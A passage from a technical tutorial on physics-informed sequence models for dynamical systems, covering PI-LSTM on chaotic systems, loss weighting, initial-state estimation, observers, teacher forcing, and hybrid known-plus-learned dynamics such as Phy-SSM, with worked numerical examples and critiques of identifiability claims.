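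Both versions also predicted the restoring force without training on measurements of it. They could do this because the governing equation fixes g as −v′ − Γa once the model has learned the velocity. But nothing fixes the scale of r, because the two networks that use it can adjust to any rescaling. The penalties apply only to the first network's outputs and quantities computed from them, so the LSTM's internal cells can evolve in any way that produces those outputs.

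### The physics-informed LSTM

Özalp, Margazoglou and Magri (2023), in *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data*, used the same general idea for chaotic systems with known equations and missing measurements. Their network, PI-LSTM, receives only the measured variables y at each step. A linear readout then produces an estimate x̂ of the full state at the next step, including variables that no sensor measured:

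x̂ = W h + b

For the residual, they avoid approximating a derivative and integrate the equations over a step:

r(i+1) = x̂(i+1) − [x̂(i) + ∫ f(x) dt], with the integral running from step i to step i+1

An explicit Runge–Kutta method or another standard solver approximates the integral, so this is the one-step residual in integral form. The loss is L_data + α L_dyn, where L_data compares only the measured variables and α is the penalty weight. The loss has no initial-condition term, and c and h start at zero for every training window.

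The penalty acts on the readout's output, x̂, not on the cells. In the smaller of the two systems tested, x̂ had 20 entries, while c and h each had 100 or 500, so at most 20 directions of h enter the residual directly. Training still shapes the cells because gradients pass through them, but the loss does not require c or the rest of h to obey any particular equation.

During training, the network receives the true measurements at every step. In testing, after a short warm-up, it runs in a closed loop, using its own predictions of the measured variables as its next inputs. In a chaotic system, even a good closed-loop prediction soon diverges from the true trajectory, so Özalp and colleagues also checked whether the long-run behaviour was right.

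### Lyapunov exponents

A standard way to describe that behaviour is to ask how fast tiny differences grow. If δ(t) is the gap between two trajectories that start extremely close together, the leading Lyapunov exponent is

λ₁ = limit of (1/T) ln(|δ(T)| / |δ(0)|) as T grows

where δ(0) is infinitesimally small. A system with D variables has D exponents, one for each independent direction. To compute them, a program moves several small perturbations along the trajectory, repeatedly makes them perpendicular again, and averages the logarithms of their growth.

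A positive λ₁ in a system whose motion stays bounded normally means chaos. If λ₁ is zero and the other exponents are negative, the system settles into a repeating cycle. If all are negative, it settles at a fixed point. The exact oscillator has two zero exponents. Its forward Euler version, with Δ = 0.1, has two exponents of about 0.05, but its motion grows without bound, so it is not chaotic. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ₁, is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

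Özalp and colleagues calculated the Lyapunov exponents of the trained LSTM from the derivatives of its update for c and h, then compared the largest ones with those of the true system. This comparison tests the internal dynamics even though the penalty applies to the outputs. But it cannot show that the internal coordinates are the physical ones, because an invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the exponents unchanged.

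### What the physics-informed LSTM recovered

The larger test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models instabilities in flame fronts. The simulation had 128 points in space, and both networks received the values at 32 of them. The comparison model, LH-LSTM, was trained on the correct values at all 128 points, while PI-LSTM used the equations in place of the missing labels. PI-LSTM was no less accurate on this system. Its prediction stayed within the chosen error limit for 2.86 Lyapunov times, compared with 2.6 for LH-LSTM, and its error in λ₁ was 0.2%, compared with 3.7%.

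The other test was Lorenz-96, a simple model of the atmosphere around a circle of latitude. This version had 20 variables and six positive Lyapunov exponents. The distance in the table is the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the unmeasured variables. It is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Unmeasured variables | Wasserstein distance | Positive exponents recovered by PI-LSTM |
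|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.05 | 6 of 6 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.31 | 3 of 6 |

LH-LSTM did much worse, although it had complete labels. In closed loop, it tended to settle into a fixed point or a repeating cycle. PI-LSTM also kept its advantage when the training data contained noise of 10% or 20% of the data's standard deviation.

The number of measured variables still mattered. With 18 or 14, PI-LSTM recovered most of the positive exponents, but with 10 it lost half of them. Özalp and colleagues compare these numbers with the Kaplan–Yorke dimension, which uses the exponents to estimate how many dimensions the long-run motion occupies and is 13.4 for this system. Their rule of thumb is to measure at least that many independent variables.

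The same researchers used a simpler residual in an earlier conference paper, *Physics-informed long short-term memory for forecasting and reconstruction of chaos* (2023). They tested it on a Lorenz-96 system with 10 variables, and the error in λ₁ was 0.28%, 8% and 11.6% with one, three and five variables unmeasured. The residual used forward differences, and the simulation that generated the data used forward Euler with the same step of 0.01, so the true data had zero residual. The experiment fairly tested whether the penalty could recover missing variables, but it could not show the harm that forward Euler does when the data come from a real system.

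The paper's data-only baseline was also weaker than the journal article's, because its unmeasured outputs received no training signal, so it could not have learned to reproduce them. More informatively, its λ₁ was negative when three or five variables were missing, so its closed-loop motion died out.

### Choosing the weights

Özalp and colleagues found no obvious way to choose the penalty weight in advance and tried 1, 10 and 100. In the earlier conference paper, they had tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁹ to 1 and reported models with weights of 0.01 and 0.001. The residual in that paper is divided by Δ = 0.01. Dividing the weights by Δ² converts them to 100 and 10 in one-step form, so the penalties were about equally strong.

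Some methods set the weights automatically. *Physics-informed machine learning surrogate for scalable simulation of thermal histories* (2025) sets each term's weight to the sum of all the terms' gradient sizes divided by that term's own gradient size. If the data gradient has size 1 and the residual gradient 0.01, the weights are 1.01 and 101, which makes the weighted gradients equal in size. The method recalculates the weights every 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and moves them a tenth of the way to the new values each time.

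*OpenPINN/PINO* (2026) lists several alternatives. Some methods learn the weights during training or adjust them according to how the losses have recently changed. Others give extra weight to individual points where the residual remains large. This is risky with a crude integrator, because the largest residuals may occur where the integrator, not the model, is least accurate.

Equal gradients don't guarantee a good balance either, because they don't reflect how noisy the measurements are or how far the designer trusts the equations. A mistaken equation does harm in proportion to its weight.

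### Reading the training curves

A designer should plot each loss separately, because the total can fall while one of its parts gets worse. If w_dyn is too large, the residual loss falls quickly while the data loss stalls or rises. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* (2026), which couples a recurrent network with a physics-informed graph network, reports this imbalance at its highest weight, where training favoured the equilibrium equation too heavily. If w_dyn is too small, the data loss falls but the residual loss levels off at a high value, and errors on new sequences may start to rise.

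The designer can find how low the residual loss should go by computing it on an accurate simulation before training. For the oscillator with a one-step forward Euler residual, this gives 0.000025. A model whose residual loss falls well below that value has begun to fit the integrator's error.

One term can dominate the total loss even when nothing is wrong. In Tahimi's small network for y′ + y = 0, the heavily weighted initial-condition loss fell from 1.2 to below 0.00001 in the first 2,090 of 15,000 epochs. By the end, the residual loss was 979 times larger than the initial-condition loss because the network had already learned the starting value.

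A programming error may be the cause when a residual loss stays flat from the start. *Residual Physics-Informed Neural Networks for High-Fidelity BLDC Motor Modeling* (2026) describes this failure in code that computes finite differences without recording the operations needed to compute gradients. The program reports the residual correctly, but the residual cannot change the weights.

### Increasing the weight gradually

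An untrained model produces nearly random states, so its residuals are large and can outweigh the data term. *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026) raises its physics weights linearly from almost zero for this reason. The motor model kept its physics weight at zero for 50 epochs, then raised it steadily until epoch 400. The data loss fell from 1.05 to 0.08 in those first 50 epochs. When the physics weight first rose above zero, the physics loss jumped and then declined.

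Raising the weight of the physics loss abruptly can undo the benefit of starting with a low one. In *Advancing Solutions for the Three-Body Problem Through Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), a high weight made early training unstable. Starting with a low weight solved that problem, but the sudden switch to full weight then made the gradients explode. Increasing the weight gradually from the beginning worked better.

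The length of the increase also matters. When *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* varied it between 5 and 50 epochs in six preliminary 50-epoch runs, the reconstruction error changed by 13% and the residual by a factor of 1.6. The longest schedule never reached full weight. A gradual schedule can make training more stable, but it doesn't change the final loss function, so it cannot correct a bad final weight or a biased residual.

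### Augmented Lagrangian methods

A penalty with a finite weight generally leaves some violation when the data and the constraint disagree. If the data term is (x − 1)² and the constraint is x = 0, adding a penalty of 9x² moves the minimum from 1 to 0.1. A weight of 99 would move it to 0.01, but very large weights make training difficult.

An augmented Lagrangian method keeps the penalty and adds a term mx, where the multiplier m starts at 0. Each round minimises the loss and then increases m by 18x, the slope of the penalty at the current x. The first round gives x = 0.1 and m = 1.8. The second minimises (x − 1)² + 1.8x + 9x² and gives x = 0.01, and the third gives 0.001. The violation shrinks tenfold per round while the penalty weight stays at 9. In a sequence model, each constraint would have its own multiplier, and a round would consist of one or more training steps instead of an exact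 minimisation.

Published versions differ in what they treat as a constraint and how they adjust the penalty:

- *Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Augmented Lagrangian Relaxation Method (AL-PINNs)* (2022) keeps the equation's residual as the quantity to minimise and makes the boundary conditions constraints. The equivalent for the oscillator would be a multiplier on the initial condition.
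- *An adaptive augmented Lagrangian method* (2023) gives every constraint its own penalty weight, which suits losses whose terms have different units and sizes.
- *Conditionally adaptive augmented Lagrangian method for physics-informed learning* (2025) raises a shared penalty weight by a fixed factor up to a cap, and one version does so only when a condition on the violation is met.

These methods reduce the need to guess a final weight, but they also remove the compromise that a soft penalty allows between the measurements and the residual. With a forward Euler residual, a moderate penalty lets accurate measurements keep the oscillator near its true circle. Multipliers on the same residual would keep growing until the model followed the Euler spiral, so enforcing the dynamics this strictly requires an accurate integrator.

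## Setting and correcting the initial state

A residual compares each state with the one before it, so it doesn't measure whether the trajectory began in the right place. If the mass starts at (1, 0) and the model starts at (0.9, 0), both trajectories satisfy the oscillator's equations exactly, but the model's swings are always 10% too small. A better integrator or a heavier penalty on the residual can't fix this error.

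How much an initial error matters depends on the system. Suppose a model has exactly the right equations, but its starting state is off by 0.001. In the damped system z′ = −z/2, the error shrinks as e^(−t/2). In the oscillator, the error obeys the same equations as the state, so it rotates without changing length. In a chaotic system with a leading Lyapunov exponent of 0.9, roughly that of the standard Lorenz system, the error grows on average as e^(0.9t) until it is about as large as the range of the motion.

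| System | Error at t = 0 | t = 2.5 | t = 5 | t = 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 0.001 | 0.00029 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| Oscillator | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chaotic | 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.090 | about 1 |

The time in the last column is ln(1000)/0.9. Making the initial state ten times more accurate delays the failure of the chaotic prediction by only ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.6 time units. An undamped pendulum falls between the last two rows because its period depends on the size of its swing, so a small error in the starting angle becomes a timing error that grows in proportion to time.

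### Writing in a known start

Because the loss term L_init is a finite penalty, it does not fully enforce the known initial state when noisy measurements disagree with it. The resulting error in the oscillator's initial state does not decay over time.

A sequence model rarely needs this compromise, because the designer can write the start directly into h(0). If two reserved units hold q and p, she sets them to 1 and 0. If a fixed projection P with independent rows gives the physical state, she sets

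h(0) = Pᵀ(PPᵀ)⁻¹z₀ + v, where Pv = 0

Multiplying by P gives exactly z₀, whatever v is. This is a hard constraint on the initial physical state, like the form 1 + t·N₁(t) that Lagaris and colleagues' method gives for the oscillator. The vector v holds everything else the model carries and can be learned in training. The state update may mix v into the physical quantities at the next step, so they might not be exact there even though they were at the start.

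### Warm-up as synchronisation

The full starting state is often unknown. The usual remedy for an LSTM is to set its cell state c and output vector h to zero, then feed it a stretch of past measurements, called a warm-up, before it starts predicting. Engineers hope that the effect of the arbitrary zeros has faded by then.

Kemeth, Bertalan and colleagues explain why it often does in *Initializing LSTM internal states via manifold learning* (2021). Their example is the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction with two oscillating concentrations, u and v, where v′ = bu − u²v and b is a constant. Suppose a sensor measures only u, and the model has learned the equation for v. During the warm-up, the measured u drives the model's version of v. Subtracting the two equations shows that the error e in v obeys

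e′ = −u(t)² e

The error shrinks as long as u is not zero, so the model synchronises with the real reaction, though this can be slow. Kemeth and colleagues trained an LSTM with four cells on u alone and compared warm-ups of different lengths. When the warm-up was too short, the predictions settled into the correct cycle but could be at the wrong point in it. In one example, the model reached the right point after a single reading by chance.

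Not every system synchronises in this way. If the oscillator's measured displacement q drives a model that obeys p′ = −q, the error in the momentum p obeys e′ = 0. The error then stays constant however long the warm-up lasts, even though two displacement readings would be enough to calculate the correct momentum. A warm-up works only if the dynamics, or something the network has learned, makes the initial error decay.

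### Estimating the start from a few readings

A learned encoder estimates the initial state directly from a short window of measurements. Chen and colleagues' backwards-reading network and the encoder in ALPS both work this way. The encoder is trained to reduce errors in the later predictions, and can then handle new sequences. Making the initial state a set of trainable numbers is simpler, but numbers fitted to one sequence don't help with a sequence that starts from a different state.

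Kemeth and colleagues fitted a map of this kind to an LSTM that they had already trained:

1. They collected short windows of u and used diffusion maps, a method that places similar windows close together, to describe each window with two coordinates.
2. They ran the LSTM on the training sequences and recorded c and h, ignoring the first ten steps.
3. They fitted a smooth function from the two coordinates to the recorded c and h.
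4. For a new sequence, they calculated the coordinates of five readings and used the function to set c and h.

The method relies on the LSTM synchronising with the reaction. Its internal state then depends only on the reaction's state, which consists of two numbers, u and v. A short window of u determines both numbers, so the LSTM's internal state is a function of that window. Under general conditions, Takens' theorem guarantees that 2n + 1 readings are enough for a system with n dimensions, so five are enough here.

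In the published test, an ordinary warm-up and the new method received the same five readings. The warm-up led to the wrong point in the cycle, while the new method's predictions closely followed the true curve. The comparison was visual, used one simulated system and included no error figures. No general proof exists that LSTMs synchronise. The method applies only after training, and setting the state correctly during training remained an open problem. The method makes c and h consistent with the data, but it doesn't give any of their entries a physical meaning.

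### Physics-informed networks for control

In *Physics-Informed Neural Nets for Control of Dynamical Systems* (2021), Antonelo, Camponogara and colleagues avoided retraining a physics-informed network for every new starting state by making that state an input. Their network, PINC, computes

ẑ(t) = N(t, z(0), x), for t between 0 and T

where x is a control input, such as a pump voltage, that stays constant during the interval. Training uses randomly chosen starting states and control inputs, with the usual initial-condition and residual terms in the loss. For their main tests they used 1,000 points for the first term and 100,000 for the second, with no measured or simulated trajectories.

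To predict beyond time T, PINC repeatedly feeds its output at T back in as the next starting state. The fed-back state then serves as a hidden state, and the network evaluated at T is the state update. If the network doesn't exactly reproduce the starting state at t = 0, it can therefore add a new error on every pass.

Antonelo and colleagues tested the loop on the Van der Pol oscillator, whose damping depends on its displacement, with T = 0.5. PINC followed a 10-second trajectory closely. Ordinary physics-informed networks trained on shorter intervals failed beyond their training range. An ordinary network trained on the full 10 seconds was slightly more accurate than PINC, probably because it had no loop in which errors could build up, but it worked only for one starting state and one control input.

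Antonelo and colleagues built PINC for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first planned action, and then plans again from the newly measured state. Prediction errors therefore accumulate only within a plan. On a system of four connected water tanks, free-running predictions visibly drifted, but the controller used only the first five steps. Its root-mean-square tracking error was 0.811, against 0.807 for a controller that solved the equations numerically. The gap in total absolute error was larger, at 876 against 544, and they noted a small offset that persisted after the water levels had settled.

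Krauss, Habich and colleagues (2024) removed the starting error by design in *Domain-decoupled Physics-informed Neural Networks with Closed-form Gradients for Fast Model Learning*. Their network, DD-PINN, doesn't take time as an input. It uses the starting state and control input to choose coefficients a, and a fixed formula g then gives the motion:

ẑ(t) = z(0) + g(a, t), where g(a, 0) = 0

In its simplest form, g is a sum of terms α[sin(βt + γ) − sin γ]. For the oscillator released from (1, 0), one term with α = 1, β = 1 and γ = π/2 gives the exact solution, q = 1 + (cos t − 1) = cos t. The formula's time derivative is also known, so computing the residual doesn't require automatic differentiation with respect to time.

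On three simulated mechanical systems, this shortened training by a factor of 5 to 38. For a two-jointed robot arm, DD-PINN trained in 7.4 hours, while Krauss and colleagues stopped PINC after 211 hours, before it converged. When run in a loop, PINC diverged after 7 seconds, while DD-PINN stayed accurate for all 28 seconds of the test. But DD-PINN also used 50 times as many points for the residual and a network of a different shape, so the exact start may explain only part of the difference. On a chain of five masses, DD-PINN predicted badly when it assumed a constant force during each interval, because the sudden changes between intervals caused false vibrations. Letting the force vary within each interval solved the problem.

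### Correcting the state with an observer

If measurements keep arriving, the model can correct its state while it runs. An observer is an algorithm that combines the known dynamics with measurements so that its estimate approaches the true state from any allowed starting estimate. For the oscillator with a displacement sensor that reads y, one observer is

q̂′ = p̂ + 2(y − q̂), p̂′ = −q̂

The term 2(y − q̂) moves the estimate towards the measurement. If the readings are exact, the errors in displacement and momentum obey

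e_q′ = e_p − 2e_q, e_p′ = −e_q

and both decay roughly like e^(−t). An observer that starts at (0, 0) when the mass is at (1, 0) has an error of 1, which falls to about 0.0006 after 10 time units. It corrects the momentum although no sensor measures it, because a wrong momentum soon produces a wrong displacement.

Increasing the factor of 2, called the gain, makes the observer respond more strongly to the sensor, including its noise. A Kalman filter calculates the gain from the expected sizes of the prediction and sensor errors. If a predicted displacement has an error variance of 0.04 and a reading has an error variance of 0.01, the gain is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, and the filter moves the estimate 80% of the way to the reading. For linear equations with Gaussian noise, the filter's update is exact Bayesian updating.

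A corrected trajectory doesn't satisfy the known equations, because each correction changes the state in a way the equations don't include. A dynamics penalty, if used, should therefore cover only the step from each corrected state to the model's next prediction, before the next correction. Otherwise, the penalty discourages the corrections.

### Learning the dynamics and the observer together

A standard observer needs known equations. In *Learning Hybrid Dynamics Models with Simulator-Informed Latent States* (2024), Ensinger, Ziesche and Trimpe considered the case where only measurements and an imperfect simulator are available, and the simulator's equations and internal state are hidden. They trained a dynamics model and an observer together, and used the simulator's outputs to correct the model's state.

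The observer keeps a vector m, which it updates by

m(n+1) = K m(n) + C s(n)

A network turns m into one part of the latent state. K is diagonal, and its trained entries have magnitudes below 1. If two copies of the observer start from different values of m and receive the same simulator outputs, each entry of their difference shrinks at every step. With an entry of 0.9 in K, about 0.5% of the corresponding difference remains after 50 steps. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network similar to an LSTM, models what the simulator's outputs can't determine, and its state still needs a warm-up on measurements. The loss compares the model with both the measurements and the simulator through separate readouts, so an error in the simulator's amplitude, for example, need not carry over to the predictions.

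The table gives root-mean-square prediction errors, averaged over five runs for the trained models. In the last row, a sine wave fitted during training replaced the simulator.

| System | GRU alone | GRU that receives simulator outputs | Learned observer and GRU | Simulator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillations | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Double-torsion pendulum | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
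| Drill string | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The corrections come from a simulator, so they can continue into the future, where there are no measurements. In the drill-string test, Ensinger and colleagues also removed 500 steps of simulator output, and the model filled the gap with its own reconstruction. The gain over giving a GRU the simulator's outputs was small on that system but large on the other three. The latent states have no direct physical interpretation.

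### Multiple shooting and teacher forcing

Measurements can also keep a model's trajectory close to the data during training. Multiple shooting cuts a long recording into segments and estimates a separate initial state for each. If errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.9 per time unit, a small error grows by a factor of about 66 million over 20 time units, but only about sixfold over a segment of 2 units. Constraints require the end of each segment to match the start of the next. If gaps remain at the end of training, the segments do not form a single solution of the equations.

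Teacher forcing avoids estimating each segment's initial state by replacing the model's state with a value computed from the data. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) computes that value by inverting a linear readout. If the readout doesn't determine the whole state, the inversion can assign wrong values to the rest. For an oscillator with only its position q measured, the standard pseudo-inverse picks the smallest state that fits the reading, (q, 0), so each replacement resets the momentum to zero. The designer would have to obtain the momentum from several readings or an observer.

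### Why chaotic data make gradients explode

Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that these methods address a basic problem with chaotic data. The training gradient contains a product of the state update's derivative matrices, one for each step, and Lyapunov exponents measure how fast that product grows. A model that reproduces chaos must amplify small changes, so its gradients grow exponentially with sequence length. The proof covers LSTMs and other common recurrent networks. Gradients stay bounded in models that settle at a stable fixed point or into a stable cycle.

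Clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, did not solve the problem in their experiments. They instead reset the state to match the data every τ steps, which breaks the product at those points. They suggest setting τ to the time in which a small error doubles, which is ln 2 divided by the leading exponent, or about 0.77 time units for an exponent of 0.9. In an LSTM trained on the Lorenz system, 30 steps between resets worked well, while 5 was too short and 200 too long. Cutting the sequence at the same points but restarting from zero, or from the model's own last state, gave much worse results, so the model needed an accurate new start as well as a shorter gradient path.

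Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, moved the state only part of the way at every step:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αz̄

Here z is the model's state, z̄ is the value computed from the data, and α lies between 0 and 1. This works like an observer with gain α and multiplies each derivative matrix in the product by 1 − α. If each step stretches a small change by at most a factor σ ≥ 1, choosing α = 1 − 1/σ prevents the product from exploding. For example, σ = 1.25 gives α = 0.2, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

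The largest possible stretch is hard to compute, and Hess and colleagues found that safe estimates of it made the forcing too strong. In practice, they estimate typical stretching from the data, start with α = 1 and reduce it during training. The forcing can then be weaker than the proof requires, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### What forcing hides in a free run

With α = 1, every training step begins from a correct state, so the loss measures only one-step errors. For the oscillator's forward Euler update with Δ = 0.1, this error is only about 0.005. Even with α = 0.2, the error stays below 0.026, but without forcing it reaches about 0.65 after 100 steps.

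If a controller receives a new measurement at every step, its designer may only need to know how well the model predicts with regular corrections. A model that has to forecast a month ahead gets no corrections during that month, so its designer needs to test it without them before trusting it.

A model with low short-term prediction error can still reproduce long-term behaviour poorly. Hess and colleagues trained the same type of network on brain recordings from 64 electrodes, once with partial forcing at every step and once with full resets at intervals. Over 20 steps, the network trained with resets had less than half the prediction error (0.25 against 0.55). But when both ran freely for a long time, its distribution of states was much further from that of the recordings (14 against 2.1, where lower is better), and so was its mix of frequencies (0.50 against 0.11). The comparison slightly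 favoured partial forcing, because they chose its α by search but set the reset interval by formula. Partial forcing with an automatically adjusted α did almost as well, at 2.4 and 0.13.

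## Building known equations into the state update

A model that has to run without corrections depends entirely on its state update. Instead of penalising departures from the known dynamics, a designer can write them into the update, where they apply at every step of every rollout. If she knows only some of the equations, a network can supply the rest:

z′ = f_known(z, x) + f_learned(z, x)

Here z is the physical part of the hidden state and x is the input. The term f_known is fixed before training, while f_learned is adjusted during training. A numerical integrator uses their sum to advance z by one time step.

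### How the learned part can cancel the known part

Suppose friction slows the oscillator, so that the true equations are q′ = p and p′ = −q − 0.2p. The designer builds in a spring of stiffness k and lets a network N learn whatever is missing:

q′ = p, p′ = −kq + N(q, p)

The intended solution is k = 1 and N = −0.2p. But k = 5 and N = 4q − 0.2p produce the same motion, and so does a spring that pushes the wrong way, with k = −1 and N = −2q − 0.2p. The built-in force therefore doesn't restrict which motions the model can learn, because N can cancel any part of it. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) identifies broad classes of hybrid models with this weakness. In theory, these models are equivalent to a neural ODE with no known terms. The first equation, q′ = p, remains a hard constraint because it has no learned term.

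All these solutions predict equally well on the training data but differ outside it. Suppose training covered displacements up to 1, and N stays flat beyond that range, as some networks do. With the mass at rest at q = 3, the intended solution still gives the correct force of −3, but the solution with k = 5 gives −15 + 4 = −11.

The known part can still be useful even if the network can cancel it. If the built-in force is nearly right, a network that starts with small outputs has only a small correction to learn, which helps when data are scarce. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, Loman and Baker (2025) studied hybrid models of chemical reactions and found that adding a network to a fully specified model sometimes has very little effect on whether data can determine the model's parameters.

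### Restricting the learned part

One remedy is APHYNITY, a method from *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) that looks for the smallest learned part, measured by its norm, that still lets the model fit the data. The solution is unique if the physical equations form a Chebyshev set, meaning every function has exactly one nearest member in the set.

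A unique solution is not always correct. Suppose the true spring stiffens as it stretches, with a force of −q − 0.1q³, and the built-in force is −kq. If the motion is treated as a cosine, the learned part is smallest at k = 1.075 for a swing of amplitude 1 and at k = 1.3 for a swing of amplitude 2. The method finds the best linear approximation to the force over the data, so k depends on how far the mass swung.

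*Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (2024) restricts the form of the learned part so that it cannot approximate the physical model. If the physical model is correct, the learned part is then zero in the best fit. A second condition ensures that the physical parameters are the same with and without the learned part. The designer can then fit the physical model first and train the learned part on the remaining error. Ordinary neural networks rarely meet these conditions because they can approximate almost any function.

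*Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (2023) keeps an ordinary network and penalises only the part of its output that the physical model could have produced. For the oscillator, the penalty would apply to a contribution proportional to q but not to the friction term.

A designer can also decide which equations may contain a learned term at all. This is the approach in Phy-SSM.

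### From a pendulum to a matrix

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Physics-Enhanced State Space Model for Long-Term Dynamics Forecasting*, designed Phy-SSM for noisy measurements taken at irregular intervals. Their example is a pendulum with friction:

θ′ = ω, ω′ = −(g/l) sin θ − (b/m) ω

where θ is the angle, ω the angular velocity, g gravity, l the length, m the mass and b the friction coefficient. The designer knows the first equation but not the length or the friction.

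State space models use matrices, and no constant matrix can turn θ into sin θ. Wang and colleagues therefore extend the state with two more entries, s = sin θ and c = cos θ. By the chain rule, s′ = ωc and c′ = −ωs. The extended state z̄ = (θ, ω, s, c) then obeys

z̄′ = (A_known + A_learned) z̄

The matrices and the mask M, which controls where learning is allowed, have these rows:

| Rate of change of | Row of A_known | Row of A_learned | Row of M |
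|---|---|---|---|
| θ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| ω | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| s | (0, 0, 0, ω) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| c | (0, 0, −ω, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

A stack of state space layers computes a full 4×4 matrix from the states and inputs. Phy-SSM multiplies each entry by the matching entry of M, which sets everything outside the second row to zero. The remaining entries, a₁ to a₄, can change with the state, the input and time. The simplest correct solution is a₂ = −b/m, a₃ = −g/l and a₁ = a₄ = 0.

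The first, third and fourth rows have no learned entries, so training cannot change them, and ω remains the rate of change of θ. Where a term is only partly known, such as an unknown rate multiplied by a known quantity, the mask allows the model to learn the unknown factor, which it then multiplies by the known one.

### Taking a step

Phy-SSM discretizes the equation with the bilinear method, the same trapezoidal rule that S4 uses. Because the matrices describe continuous time, the step length can vary between measurements.

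Take g/l = 10, b/m = 0.7 and a step of 0.05, and start at θ = 0.5 and ω = 1. If the matrix keeps the old value of ω throughout the step, the new state is

θ = 0.5430, ω = 0.7194, s = 0.5227, c = 0.8525

The computed angle θ, 0.5430, is accurate to about 0.00005, but s is 0.5227 and the sine of θ is 0.5167. The pair (s, c) rotated at the old speed while the pendulum slowed down, so it now represents an angle of 0.5500. The equations for s and c are exact in continuous time, but the extended state is consistent only if s and c match θ. Recomputing them from θ before each step prevents the mismatch from growing.

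### Tying the encoder to the physics

Phy-SSM makes two estimates of the physical state at each step, both of them probability distributions. A sequential encoder, itself a state space model, computes one from the current measurement and its memory of earlier measurements. The physical update predicts the other from the previous state, and a decoder turns this predicted state into a predicted measurement.

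The loss has three parts:

L = reconstruction error + β·KL + λ·mean of |z − z*|²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the predicted one. In the last term, z is a sample from the physical prediction and z* is a sample from the encoder. Unlike the mask, this term is a soft constraint. It discourages the encoder from producing states that fit the measurements but that the physical update could not reach.

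During the observed period, each prediction starts from the encoder's estimate at the previous step. After the last measurement, the model starts each prediction from its own previous one, so only this later period tests a free rollout.

Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for COVID-19, 100 for drones and 10,000 for vehicles. The exact value mattered little on the drone data, where the extrapolation error stayed between 0.269 and 0.285 as λ varied between 1 and 100 and β between 0.1 and 10. These tests used one random seed.

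### What the uniqueness proof assumes

Wang and colleagues claim that the split between known and learned dynamics is unique when it minimises the loss. They argue that A_known and A_learned never use the same entry, so they cannot interfere with each other. The proof assumes that exactly one function f, the sum of the two parts, minimises the loss. With the known part fixed, the learned part is f minus the known part, so most of the uniqueness follows directly from the assumption.

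The proof's further conclusion, that the matrix entries are unique, does not follow. Adding ω to a₁ and subtracting θ from a₂ in the pendulum's second row contributes ωθ − θω = 0 at every state, so the motion is the same although the matrix is different. This would be impossible if the entries were constant, but Phy-SSM's entries can depend on the state. A scientist therefore can't assume that the learned a₂ is the true friction.

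Putting known and learned terms in separate entries does not prevent cancellation either. Suppose the designer knows that g/l is 10 and writes −10 in the third position of the second row, leaving the other three positions free. The network can set a₁ to 10 sin θ/θ, which cancels gravity. In Wang and colleagues' pendulum, each row is entirely known or entirely learned, so this problem does not arise.

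The assumption of a single best f is also doubtful when the model learns its own decoder. If every angle and angular velocity is halved, and the second row and the decoder adjust to match, the first equation still holds, and the reconstruction error and the KL term need not change. The squared distance between z and z* falls to a quarter, so the smaller scale gives a lower loss, as it does with a learned projection.

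In *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, Holler and Morina (2024) proved a uniqueness result for partial differential equations under more explicit conditions. The result holds in the limit of full, noiseless measurements, and a chosen regularisation selects one of the solutions that fit. Uniqueness proofs also don't show how trained models perform in practice. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies of hybrid models with latent states never measured identifiability in their experiments.

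### Results on drones, COVID-19 and vehicles

The drone recordings contain about 1,010 measurements a second. Phy-SSM received 800 time steps and predicted the next 200, or about a fifth of a second. The designer knew the standard equations for a four-rotor drone but not this drone's inertia, motor delay, or thrust and torque coefficients.

The table gives mean absolute errors on normalised data, averaged over three random seeds. S5 is also the version of Phy-SSM without the physical update.

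| Model | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | 0.106 | 0.843 |
| Latent ODE (learned dynamics only) | 0.318 | 0.361 |
| GOKU (partly known equations in a neural ODE) | 0.329 | 0.346 |
| Phy-SSM without the encoder penalty | 0.093 | 0.301 |
| Full Phy-SSM | 0.100 | 0.273 |

Adding the physical update to S5 cut the extrapolation error from 0.843 to 0.301, and the penalty cut it further to 0.273. The penalty also raised the interpolation error from 0.093 to 0.100, though that difference is close to the variation between seeds. Wang and colleagues explain the trade-off by saying that without the penalty, the model relies too much on the observed trajectory when learning its latent states.

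The first drop reflects more than the value of the known equations. The latent ODE reached 0.361 without known equations, so S5 extrapolated unusually poorly on this task. The physical update also gave the model an explicit integrator and a new latent state. A version of Phy-SSM with every mask entry set to 1 and no known matrix would separate these effects, but the published ablation does not include one.

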